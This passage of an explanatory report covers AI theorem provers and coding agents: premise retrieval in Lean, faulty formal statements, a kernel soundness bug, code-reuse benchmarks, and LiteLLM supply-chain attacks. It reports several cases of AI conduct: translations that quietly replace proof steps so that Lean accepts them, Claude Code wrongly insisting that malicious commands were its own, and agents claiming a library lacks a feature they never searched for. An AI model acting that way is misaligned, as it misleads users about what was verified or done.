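The improvement may come from how the model is trained rather than from the dependency network. In *Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean*, Petrovčič, Narváez and Todorovski (2025) added a similar network to ReProver and raised recall in the top ten from 39.6% to 50.0%. But performance went up slightly when they removed parts of the network, and they suspect the gain came from a different training loss and a different choice of wrong examples. The loss also appears to matter for DAPS. When Chen and colleagues trained it on one premise at a time instead of a group, its recall in the top 32 on held-out files dropped from about 89% to 56%.

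Finding more of the right lemmas doesn't always lead to more proofs. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems, DAPS raised the success rate of a small prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, from 49.9% to 54.0%, but the premises from LeanHammer's selector lowered it to 48.9%. With another small prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, LeanHammer's selector did marginally better than DAPS. Chen and colleagues note that neither prover had been trained to use a supplied list of premises.

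| Prover and problems | Proved without retrieval | Proved with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| LeanHammer, 500 Mathlib theorems (Zhu and colleagues) | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 100 graduate algebra problems (Gao and colleagues) | 4% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50 Mathlib theorems (Gao and colleagues) | 4% | 14% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, competition problems, four attempts (Chen and colleagues) | 49.9% | 54.0% |
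| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, competition problems, four attempts (Chen and colleagues) | 48.2% | 49.1% |

Retrieval made the most difference on advanced algebra and on Mathlib's own theorems, which build on many earlier results. It made little difference on competition problems, which probably depend less on the library. The provers also differ between rows, so the comparison is only rough.

All of these provers are weaker than the best current models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a strong agent can make up for a poor search engine by rewording its queries, or can skip the search and prove the missing lemma itself. Retrieval may have little effect on whether such an agent finds a proof, but they argue that the agent still needs existing results to write a short proof that follows the community's conventions.

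### What Lean's check leaves to people

Lean certifies that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, not that the statement means what its author intended, a point stressed by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A BEGINNER’S GUIDE ON HOW TO AUTOFORMALIZE MATHEMATICS IN LEAN*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates the problem with this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

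`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

An assistant asked to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean might write that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and if a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. Lean still accepts the statement because it is well-formed, and the error would come to light only when someone tried to prove it. An assistant could even prove the statement false, and Lean would be right to accept that proof, although Fermat's Last Theorem is true. An assistant can avoid the mistake by retrieving Mathlib's own definition, `FermatLastTheorem`, which requires a, b and c to be nonzero.

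This error would be noticed because it makes the theorem impossible to prove. An error that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author had tried to exclude zero but typed `a < 0` instead of `0 < a`. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem would cover no cases, and Lean would accept a proof of a line or two.

Anyone who reads Lean well can spot such a slip in a single line, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to define the objects the conjecture is about.

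His other example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The list consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a verified Lean proof of the theorem. The statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and its file imports over 250,000 lines of that library, of which about 5,600 contain the essential definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is correct.

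That evidence helps rule out one kind of mistake. If the library had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and so unprovable. But a proof can't rule out a faulty definition that lets extra groups onto the list, because that would only make the theorem easier to prove. Tau Ceti is therefore only a partly vetted artifact, since Lean has checked its proofs but people have not reviewed all its definitions.

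Sometimes the code doesn't state the right theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 results with code, Xena counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never promised that the code would cover the main results, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to a paper is likely to assume that it does.

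A Lean proof and a written proof of the same statement may use different arguments. In *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. They find that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system translating a written proof succeeds once Lean accepts the result, even if the system repaired or replaced steps along the way. The Lean code may then prove the theorem while the written proof contains a mistake.

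Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. So no program can do the comparison reliably in all cases, though this doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking one particular statement.

Mathlib reduces how much of this comparison each reader has to do. If a theorem's statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, a reader has to check how the statement combines them, but can rely on the library's reviewers to have checked the definitions themselves. An assistant therefore has reason to retrieve definitions even if it writes every proof itself. But misfits become dangerous again with definitions, because Lean will not report an error if the assistant picks a sound definition that isn't the one the user meant.

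### A false proof that passed the checker

Lean's guarantee also depends on its kernel, the small program that verifies every proof. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The kernel accepted the disproof even though it was wrong.

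In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces the failure to how the kernel handled certain nested types. A type can contain another type, as when a tree contains a list of smaller trees. To process such a type, the kernel builds an auxiliary one. If the inner type had a parameter that its contents never mentioned, the kernel dropped that parameter from the auxiliary type before checking it, so an invalid expression there could go undetected. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, but the exploit bypassed it by using a metaprogram (code that writes Lean code) to send the faulty definition directly to the kernel.

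On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, from which any statement follows, and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later.

Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker meant to catch this kind of mistake. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but the week-old version that accepted the proof had a different one, which made it wrongly accept the expression that the kernel failed to inspect. According to a release note from Lean (2026), the kernel's bug could be exploited even against comparator, another of the project's checking tools.

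Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, is sceptical of second checkers in his Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knows of no case in which one caught an error that the first had missed. He compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it won't start either. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from published false proofs, but they suggest that two checkers are safer than one.

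*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under heavy human supervision. The proof assumes that a standard kind of set theory is consistent. It doesn't cover compiler bugs, so there is also a version in Rust. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Breitner, who created con-leche, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Breitner has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

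With these checkers available, a kernel bug is probably a smaller worry than a wrong definition. Human review also gives some protection against kernel bugs. The July exploit needed an unusual metaprogram, which a Mathlib reviewer would probably have questioned, but nobody can review millions of lines of generated code that closely.

### Verifying a result once or building a library

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that one of its internal models had written in 11 days. At 13 million lines, the proof is about five times as long as all of Mathlib. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard's post on the announcement, the model followed a 1995 account of the original proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Along the way, it formalised several advanced theories that Mathlib's users might also want. Buzzard has been formalising a more modern proof.

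Checking so much code requires a powerful computer. Buzzard's ran out of memory, and he could compile the proof only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. De Moura mentions another project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. He warns that the current way of running external checkers doesn't scale to such sizes.

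Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, call the Fermat proof impressive but doubt that the code has much lasting value. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so confirming it adds little. Code that other mathematicians could build on would add something, but Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues think this code is probably not suitable for that.

The work on sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal spheres can fill a space, is a more direct test of reuse. A team was formalising Maryna Viazovska's solution in eight dimensions when the company Math, Inc. completed a version with AI in February 2026. The team tried to clean up the generated code, decided it wasn't worth the trouble, discarded it and started again. They still used a good deal of AI in the rewrite, so their objection was to code that nobody had written for reuse rather than to AI itself.

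Pruning can make generated code much shorter. Hales reports that it cut Math, Inc.'s proof of the 24-dimensional case from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. But shorter code isn't necessarily reusable. Other proofs can use a lemma only if it is stated generally enough and uses the same definitions they do. Similarly, a function that a coding agent writes to suit one program may not be reusable in others.

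Many mathematicians don't need reusable code, and Liehr and colleagues write for those who only want to know whether their own theorem is correct. The quality of the proof code hardly matters to them, as long as Lean accepts it and the author can read the statement. Learning to read statements takes far less time than learning to write proofs. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that a model had formalised his papers correctly.

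Taylor also uses verification during the research. A paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations typically splits into five or six nearly independent parts, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the whole paper. If a model verifies each part as he finishes it, he can take more risks with the next. A curated library would do little to catch those mistakes, because the results are new and nobody else has checked them. Polishing code for a lemma that may not be in the final draft would also waste effort.

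The case for verifying results once still depends on a library. Taylor uses Lean mainly because Mathlib exists, and the guide's basic prompts are for papers that are self-contained apart from what Mathlib covers. Without Mathlib, a model would have to formalise the background as well, and the author would have to check many more definitions. The next author would also have to start from the same point as the last, unless someone adds the useful parts of each verified paper to a library.

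Avigad and colleagues argue that if few people do that work, formalising everything quickly and badly could leave mathematicians with expensive libraries that nobody uses and discourage the slower work of building good ones. In their view, a poor formalisation of a known result is worse than none. Several of them have long worked on Mathlib, so they are not neutral. The claim is reasonable for results that others will build on, but it seems too strong for a researcher who only wants to catch an error. They accept that verification mattered for the Navier–Stokes result, which was new and had a mostly incomprehensible written proof. The Lean proof removed most of the doubt about whether the result was true, but it didn't help people understand why.

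A much older objection applies to any proof that nobody reads. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to each other, simplifying it, and using the result in their own work, which tends to expose errors. They concluded that formal verifications of computer programs could not earn the same trust as ordinary proofs, because they are so long and tedious that nobody does any of this with them.

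The objection is now much weaker as a doubt about whether each step follows. Several independent checkers can go through millions of steps that no person would read, and they are much less likely than a tired referee to miss a gap. The objection is still a serious one about whether the definitions mean what they should. The unchecked definitions of the sporadic groups are just the sort of text that DeMillo and his colleagues had in mind, since a great deal depends on them and hardly anyone has a reason to read them.

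Mathlib puts its formal proofs through something like the social process they described. Reviewers read the definitions, and later contributors use them. If a definition is wrong, someone who tries to prove a familiar fact about it will often fail and find out why. A definition that appears in only one proof isn't tested this way, however many times Lean checks that proof.

AI can also speed up this kind of work. In 2026 David Muñoz-Lahoz, one of Taylor's co-authors, began a reusable library for Banach lattices, a topic in analysis, once models could write the Lean code. Taylor says that Muñoz-Lahoz had the core theory in place within two months and then began teaching others to contribute.

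## Whether coding agents use the libraries they have

A coding agent that overlooks an existing function can write it again, much as a prover can reprove a lemma it failed to find. But the repository then contains two versions of the function, and a programmer who fixes a bug in one may not know about the other. Agents often rewrite existing functions, and the remedy depends on the reason. An agent that never found the function needs better search, while one that read it and rewrote it anyway needs different instructions or training. An agent may also be right to write its own code if the existing function doesn't fit or a few new lines are simpler than another dependency.

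### Reading a function and then rewriting it

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) introduces RepoReuse, a benchmark of 75 tasks in five established Python libraries. Each task has five turns. In each turn, the agent receives a new requirement and adds a file of about three functions to the library's repository. Files from earlier turns stay in the repository, but each turn is a new session that starts without the context of the earlier ones. From the second turn on, the requirement lists the agent's earlier functions, with their locations and behaviour, and encourages the agent to reuse them. It never names the library's own functions, so the agent has to find those itself.

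GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote the requirements and a reference solution for each turn. The existing functions that the reference solution calls are that turn's targets, and Ma and colleagues use three measures of what the agent does with them:

- The reuse rate is the share of targets that the agent's new code calls. If the reference solution calls four of the agent's earlier functions and the agent calls two of them, its reuse rate for its own code is 50%.
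- Recall is the share of targets that the agent read during the turn. Reading one line of a function counts.
- The duplicated-chain rate is the share of chains in which the agent has rewritten at least one target so far. A target counts as rewritten if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that the target itself calls. (Targets that call fewer than three functions don't count.)

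Ma and colleagues ran four models in each of two harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and run its commands, for a total of 3,000 turns. The table averages the eight combinations of model and harness.

| Measure | First turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of repository functions | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Reuse of repository functions | about 65% | about 61% |
| Reuse of the agent's own earlier functions | 83.9% (second turn) | 69.1% |
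| Duplicated chains | 13.8% | 50.8% |

As the chains went on, the agents read far less of the repository but called nearly as many of its functions. Ma and colleagues suggest that by then the agents could copy the calls from their own earlier files. The larger problem was there from the start, when agents called only about two-thirds of the repository functions in the reference solution. Over the whole benchmark, even the best combination (DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in the OpenCode harness) missed 24% of these functions, and Qwen3.7-plus missed about half. Agents were more likely to call functions they had read, so poor search probably explains part of this gap.

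Reuse of the agents' own functions fell by 15 points even though every combination read at least 98.9% of them, so search can't explain the drop. In one chain, set in the plotting library seaborn, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that centres a column of numbers within groups. At the next turn it needed the same calculation, read its earlier code in full, and wrote the logic again. The new file had 262 lines, compared with 68 in the reference solution, which called the earlier function. Both of the agent's files passed all their tests.

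By the fifth turn, about half of the chains contained duplicated logic. Once a chain counts as duplicated, it stays that way, so a constant 13.8% chance at each turn would produce a rate of about 52% after five. The rise therefore doesn't by itself mean that agents duplicate more at later turns. But the duplicates accumulate, and a benchmark that only counts passed tests wouldn't reveal them, since pass rates barely moved.

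The agent may have been right to skip some of the missed targets. Its own earlier functions are not vetted artifacts, because nobody else has checked them. Qwen3.7-plus passed every test in only about 30% of its turns, so many of the functions it didn't reuse probably contained faults. But it never saw the test results, and rewriting a faulty function along the same lines may well repeat the fault. The reuse rate also drops when the agent misses a call but not when it makes an unsuitable one, so a high rate doesn't prove good judgment.

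### Notes about earlier work

In the OpenCode harness, Ma and colleagues then varied the notes that Qwen3.7-plus received about its earlier turns, but kept the earlier files in the repository throughout.

| Notes | Reuse of own functions | Recall of repository functions | Duplicated chains at the fifth turn | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 55.5% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| List of interfaces | 67.8% | 35.1% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
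| Full source code | 29.2% | 38.5% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

A function's interface is what a caller needs to know: its name, location, inputs, outputs and behavior. Giving the model a list of interfaces more than doubled reuse. Giving it the complete source code didn't help, and the model tended to rewrite that code instead of importing it.

The list of interfaces may have worked better than the source code because it was a short index, or because it came with a sentence encouraging the agent to reuse those functions, which the source code did not. The general instructions in all three conditions did suggest reusing existing modules where it made sense. A fourth condition, with the source code and the same encouragement, would show which difference mattered. The result also comes from a single model in a single harness.

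Giving a coding agent a short list and asking it to use the list is easy enough to try without knowing whether the list or the request is responsible for the effect. But the list seems to have discouraged the agent from looking for functions that weren't on it. The agent opened about 28 files per turn with no notes and half as many with the list, and it reused fewer of the library's own functions with the list (50.5% compared with 58.9%). The library's functions were the reviewed ones, so a project that keeps such a list should probably add them to it.

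### What a library adds to the finished program

A count of function calls doesn't establish that the calls improved the program. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, measured the programs themselves. Their benchmark, LibraryDesignBench, has 242 programming problems that cover the domains of 15 established libraries, such as pandas for data tables and clap for command-line tools. Three relatively cheap models solved each problem with the established library, with a library that another agent had written, or with no library. For comparison, experts prepared a reference program for each problem using the established library. The score is

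$$\text{score}=100\times\text{average of }q^2\rho,\qquad \rho=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\min\left\{\frac{m(\text{reference})}{m(\text{program})},\,1\right\}$$

Here $q$ is the share of tests that the program passes and $\rho$ is its simplicity. The four measures $m$ are the number of lines, the number of branches, a count of branches that gives more weight to nested ones, and Halstead volume, which grows with the number of operators and names. A program twice as large as the reference on every measure has a simplicity of 0.5. Squaring $q$ gives correctness extra weight. For example, a program of the reference's size that passes 80% of its tests scores 64, while one that is 1.5 times the size and passes every test scores 67.

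| Library | Score | Tests passed | Simplicity (×100) | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 | $0.098 |
| Established | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 | $0.240 |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 | $0.174 |
| Written by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% | 42.0 | $0.175 |

The established libraries made the programs simpler but not more correct. The one-point difference in tests passed is within the margin of error. A program about 2.2 times the reference's size on every measure would get a simplicity score of 46.3, and one about 1.6 times its size would get 61.5. Each problem also cost nearly two and a half times as much with the libraries, because the agents used two to three times as many tokens.

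In the cost formula, $r$ was higher than $g$, and retrieving did not reduce the errors that the tests could detect. It did leave less code for someone to read and maintain, a benefit that the formula omits. That may well be worth 14 cents a problem, but we can't tell from the benchmark, because Orlanski and colleagues did not measure security, running speed or the effort of upkeep. They also included only problems that an agent could reasonably solve without a library. The gap in correctness would presumably be much larger for tasks that almost require a library, such as encoding video.

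The best agent-written libraries did slightly better than the established ones, while the worst did more harm than good. This is some support for generating libraries, but in 11 of the 15 domains the agents reproduced the established library's abstractions. They had no internet access and no library of the relevant kind to copy, so they presumably remembered the designs from training.

Even with a library available, the programs were longer than the experts' versions. To find out why, Orlanski and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, audit 810 programs built on agent-written libraries. The audit attributed the extra code to rigid or wordy interfaces in 64% of cases, to missing features in 14%, and to the agent missing a simpler way to use the library in 18%. It classified each problem by the smallest change to the library that would have prevented it, which tends to make the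 library look at fault. Still, an agent may have a good reason not to use a function it finds, such as when calling the function takes ten lines of conversion code and writing a replacement takes eight.

### Searching for names the agent already knows

LibraryUseBench, from the same paper, gives every agent the established library and compares the agents. The scoring is the same. Opus 5.5 scored highest of the eight models, at 66.9.

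Orlanski and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Luna four prompts. They recorded which of the reference program's functions and types Luna used, which were shown to it but not used, and which were neither shown to it nor used.

| Prompt | Used | Seen but not used | Neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the library and write little code | 55% | 9% | 36% | 37.0 |
| Use the library as much as possible, and read its documentation first | 64% | 22% | 14% | 36.5 |
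| Search before writing anything by hand, then delete whatever the library already does | 74% | 18% | 8% | 44.3 |
| Match each requirement to a library function first, then justify every remaining line | 78% | 17% | 5% | 45.5 |

The second prompt largely fixed Luna's failure to find functions, but Luna did not use more than half of the functions it newly saw, and its score did not improve. The score rose only with prompts that also told Luna to check its own code against the library. Even then, Luna saw but did not use about one in six of the functions that the experts relied on. Some of these omissions may have been reasonable, since the reference is one of several good solutions.

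Luna only partly followed the last prompt. After its first successful run, it mentioned auditing its code in 56% of attempts but went back to the library in only 40%.

Prompts mainly changed how much of the library ended up in the program, while reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem, mainly affected whether the program worked. With the last prompt, raising effort from low to high increased the share of tests passed from 51.4% to 84.5%, and Luna read about 15 library files instead of 2.

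The agents rarely used the task's wording in their searches. Across the runs, 64% to 87% of their search terms looked like names from code, and only 16% to 20% shared a word with the task description. They were checking for functions they already expected to exist. This works well for a library the model learned in training. In 24% of its attempts with the first prompt, Luna never opened the library. All of these attempts involved well-known libraries, and 92% of the resulting programs still imported the library. Opus 5.5 got its top score while opening an average of 1.4 library files per attempt.

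The method fails when the agent doesn't know the name or misreads the result. One problem called for stemming, which reduces words like "running" to "run" so that a search engine can match them. The library, tantivy, has a built-in stemmer. At low effort, Luna searched for `Stemmer` but kept only the first 100 lines of results, which cut off the relevant part. It concluded that tantivy had no built-in stemming, and scored 0. All six attempts at medium and high effort used the built-in version and scored between 79 and 96. In a hand-checked sample of 150 attempts, agents had searched for the missing feature before only 22% to 38% of their claims that a library lacked something.

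### When Claude Code writes its own

Those agents had a library installed and instructions to use it. An agent adding a feature to a new project usually has to choose the tool as well. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 2,430 open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", in four starter projects. The requests covered 20 categories of tool but never named a specific tool. Ong and Vikati could identify a main choice in 2,073 responses, and 252 of those choices (12%) were custom code.

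Their firm, Amplifying, headlined this result "agents build, not buy". Custom code was the most common single answer, ahead of GitHub Actions, a service for automated testing and release, with 152. But the total for custom code came from 12 categories, while GitHub Actions competes in only one. Claude Code wrote its own feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) in 69% of cases but chose Stripe for payments in 91%. By July 2026, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* described the February results as those of "a model that buys", which fits the numbers better.

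That second report repeated the requests with two newer models and found more building:

| Model | Custom code, all categories | Custom code, caching |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Fable 5 | 21.4% | 57% |

Amplifying attributes the change to the new generation of models, partly because the two newest have the same training cutoff and behave similarly. It collected their answers in June, four months after the others, so changes to Claude Code may also have contributed. Even these models chose an existing tool about four times in five.

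Fable 5 could name the tools it passed over. A cache keeps recent results in memory so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. Fable wrote 16 of its own, and each came with a note naming Redis, a widely used caching system, as the eventual replacement. In one project, it explained that an in-memory cache was right for a program running as a single process. That seems like a good decision, because Redis would have been another service to install and run. In another project, it wrote its own login system because Supabase, a hosted alternative, required an account and keys that only a person could create. The user might have preferred to spend two minutes signing up. Amplifying considers the small local version fine for a cache but worth a second look for a login system.

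Solutions counted as "custom" can also use existing libraries. In February, every identifiable choice for authentication in the Python project counted as custom. The typical solution used no login service, but it imported existing libraries for the cryptography: passlib to hash passwords and python-jose to handle login tokens. The counts are approximate because Claude Code classified its own responses. When Ong and Vikati reviewed 50 of the custom ones by hand, about 80% were genuinely custom, which would put the February share nearer 10%.

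The overall percentage of custom code choices depends heavily on the questions. In the different set of 12 categories covered by Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.6 chose custom code 33% of the time, compared with 13.7% in the original set. OpenAI's Codex did so 28% of the time. For user permissions, the figures were 81% for Claude Code and 55% for Codex. A team would learn more from the figure for the kind of feature it is adding than from the overall percentage.

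Models can also import libraries they don't need. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier study in which eight language models used popular libraries such as NumPy unnecessarily in roughly 45% of cases. Lulla and Zhang have registered a plan for the first controlled experiment on whether a project's instructions change an agent's choice between using existing libraries and writing custom code. Claude Code and Codex will build five systems, including a web server and a message broker. Some runs will have no instructions about libraries, some a request to prefer existing ones, and some a request to prefer custom code. The plan also covers outright prohibitions and whether the agents tell the user which libraries they added. There are no results yet.

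### Duplicated code in real repositories

In established projects, agents mostly work with the libraries already there. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 pull requests, or proposed changes, that agents submitted to public repositories. They found that 29.5% imported a library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency. Nobody has established how often a good programmer would do either, so we can't tell from these figures whether agents import too little. Twist and Zhang suspect that agents add few dependencies partly because they have trouble installing packages.

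*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with human programmers across 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. The study used embeddings to compare every new function with the functions already in the repository, and recorded the highest similarity for each pull request. The average was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Similar functions aren't always duplicates, and one project may be unusual, but the result is consistent with the rewriting in RepoReuse.

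Reviewers don't seem to have objected. In a larger sample, Huang and colleagues used a sentiment classifier on review comments and found less anger and disgust towards agents' pull requests than towards people's. They infer that reviewers overlook the redundancy because the code looks plausible. The classifier only detects tone, though, so it could miss polite comments pointing out duplicate code.

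The largest data set comes from the software companies GitClear and GitKraken, which analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that repeated blocks of five or more lines became 81% more common. Calls to other functions in new commits fell by 35%. Moved code, which often means a programmer is reorganising code for wider use, fell by 70%. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, says the rise in duplication has recently slowed.

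These trends fit the experiments, but they can't isolate the effect of AI. Only about a quarter of the commits were AI-assisted, and other programming habits may have changed over the same years. Comparisons between programmers who use AI and those who don't can be skewed by who chooses to use it. GitClear's *AI Research Background* summarises an earlier study in which the heaviest users produced four to ten times as much durable code as non-users, and attributes the gap partly to this self-selection.

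Agents can also duplicate code between repositories, where nobody working on one project would see the other copy. In *Super Library Agent*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2026) had agents build groups of related applications one after another while maintaining a shared library. In a simple version, one agent looked for common code and moved it into the library, but it missed much of what the applications had in common, and on the website tasks it concentrated complexity in fewer, larger functions. In the improved version, one model describes each block of code in plain language, and another compares the descriptions to find blocks that do the same job. The applications then worked about as well as ones built separately, with less code and less duplication. Gao and colleagues search Mathlib in much the same way. A coding agent with a similar index could search for "reduce words to their stems"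 and find tantivy's stemmer without knowing its name.

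## The risks of importing a package and of generating its replacement

An agent that imports a library avoids duplicating it, but an installed package can run code on the user's machine, so an attacker who publishes a malicious version can do the same. Generated code avoids this risk, but it may contain flaws that users of a maintained library found and fixed long ago.

### Two attacks on LiteLLM

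LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs one interface to models from many companies. A machine that runs it often holds the keys to several paid services, so the library is an attractive target. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. They had probably stolen the upload credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its automated builds.

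The malware gathered passwords, cloud credentials, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to the attackers' server, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the theft, even if no program used the library, because the release contained a `.pth` file, which Python runs every time it starts.

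An engineer at FutureSearch noticed the LiteLLM attack only because the malware had a bug. Each run of the malicious file started another Python process, which ran the file again, and the laptop froze with about 11,000 processes open. The engineer had not asked for LiteLLM, but the code editor Cursor had started an old plugin that depended on it without specifying a version. The installer therefore fetched the newest release, which was six minutes old by FutureSearch's timeline. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* reports that Claude Code first insisted the suspicious commands were its own, but later found the package and reproduced the attack in a container.

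PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes, and the downloads at over 119,000. It estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching whatever version was newest. (LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives an exposure of only about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the registry and its figure is probably the better one.)

In October, an attacker got through LiteLLM's rebuilt release process. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace this second attack to a key that the company accidentally published in May. The company removed the file containing the key but never revoked the key itself, and the attacker eventually used it to gain full control of LiteLLM's repositories and the access tokens of two engineers. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in the office,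 but the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish more often, so any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to trigger the release and the other's to approve it.

PyPI carried the malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, for about an hour and 45 minutes. The security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen cloud logins.

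A package's good reputation and years of use are evidence about the versions people have already used, but much weaker evidence about a new release. In March, a careful user could at least have compared the PyPI package with the clean code on GitHub. In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the malicious release, so the signature was genuine.

New releases can also contain ordinary mistakes. LiteLLM describes a one-line change in August 2026 that passed its records of failed requests through an existing function for hiding credentials. The function worked on its original inputs, but these records contained a reference back to the list that held them, and the data roughly doubled in size with every retry. When one customer's database connection failed, the program tried to allocate 27 GB of memory at once, and the customer's service went down.

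The laptop at FutureSearch received LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, a package that another package needs. In *Dependency cooldowns in rust*, ekse (2026) adds one package, console, to a Rust project and the installer brings in five more, so a programmer who carefully checks console has checked only one of the six.

The risk also depends on how often a project fetches the newest version. The malicious LiteLLM releases were on PyPI for a little over four hours in total, so someone who installed the library once, at a random moment in 2026, had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting one. A build server that fetched the newest version every hour would have installed malware in both attacks. Most packages were not attacked this way, so the average risk across packages is presumably much lower.

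### Karpathy's argument for copying simple functions

After the March attack, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that programmers should reconsider how much they import, because any package in the dependency tree could be malicious. *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack* reports that he proposed having a language model "yoink" simple functions (copy them into the project) instead of importing a large library.

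LiteLLM's code is a good example of how replacing a package can reduce risk. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, including mistralai, the official package for using Mistral's models. LiteLLM also connects to Mistral, but its developers say the attack didn't affect it because it sends the web requests with its own code and never imports mistralai. They had replaced a narrow package that was easy to do without, but kept httpx, the general-purpose web library that code uses, which would be hard to rewrite.

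A Claude Code plugin called yoink follows a similar rule. According to HN Showcase, it rewrites only the functions a project uses and tests them against the original's expected results, but keeps basic building blocks even if the project barely uses them. An earlier extraction by Karpathy worked, according to the blog gu-log (2026), because the code was self-contained, mostly matrix operations and conversions between number types. Copying a function is much harder when it depends heavily on the rest of its library. Copying would also be a poor way to replace all of LiteLLM, which supports over 100 models, though a program that needs only one of them could probably use a few lines of its own code instead.

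### Package names that models invent

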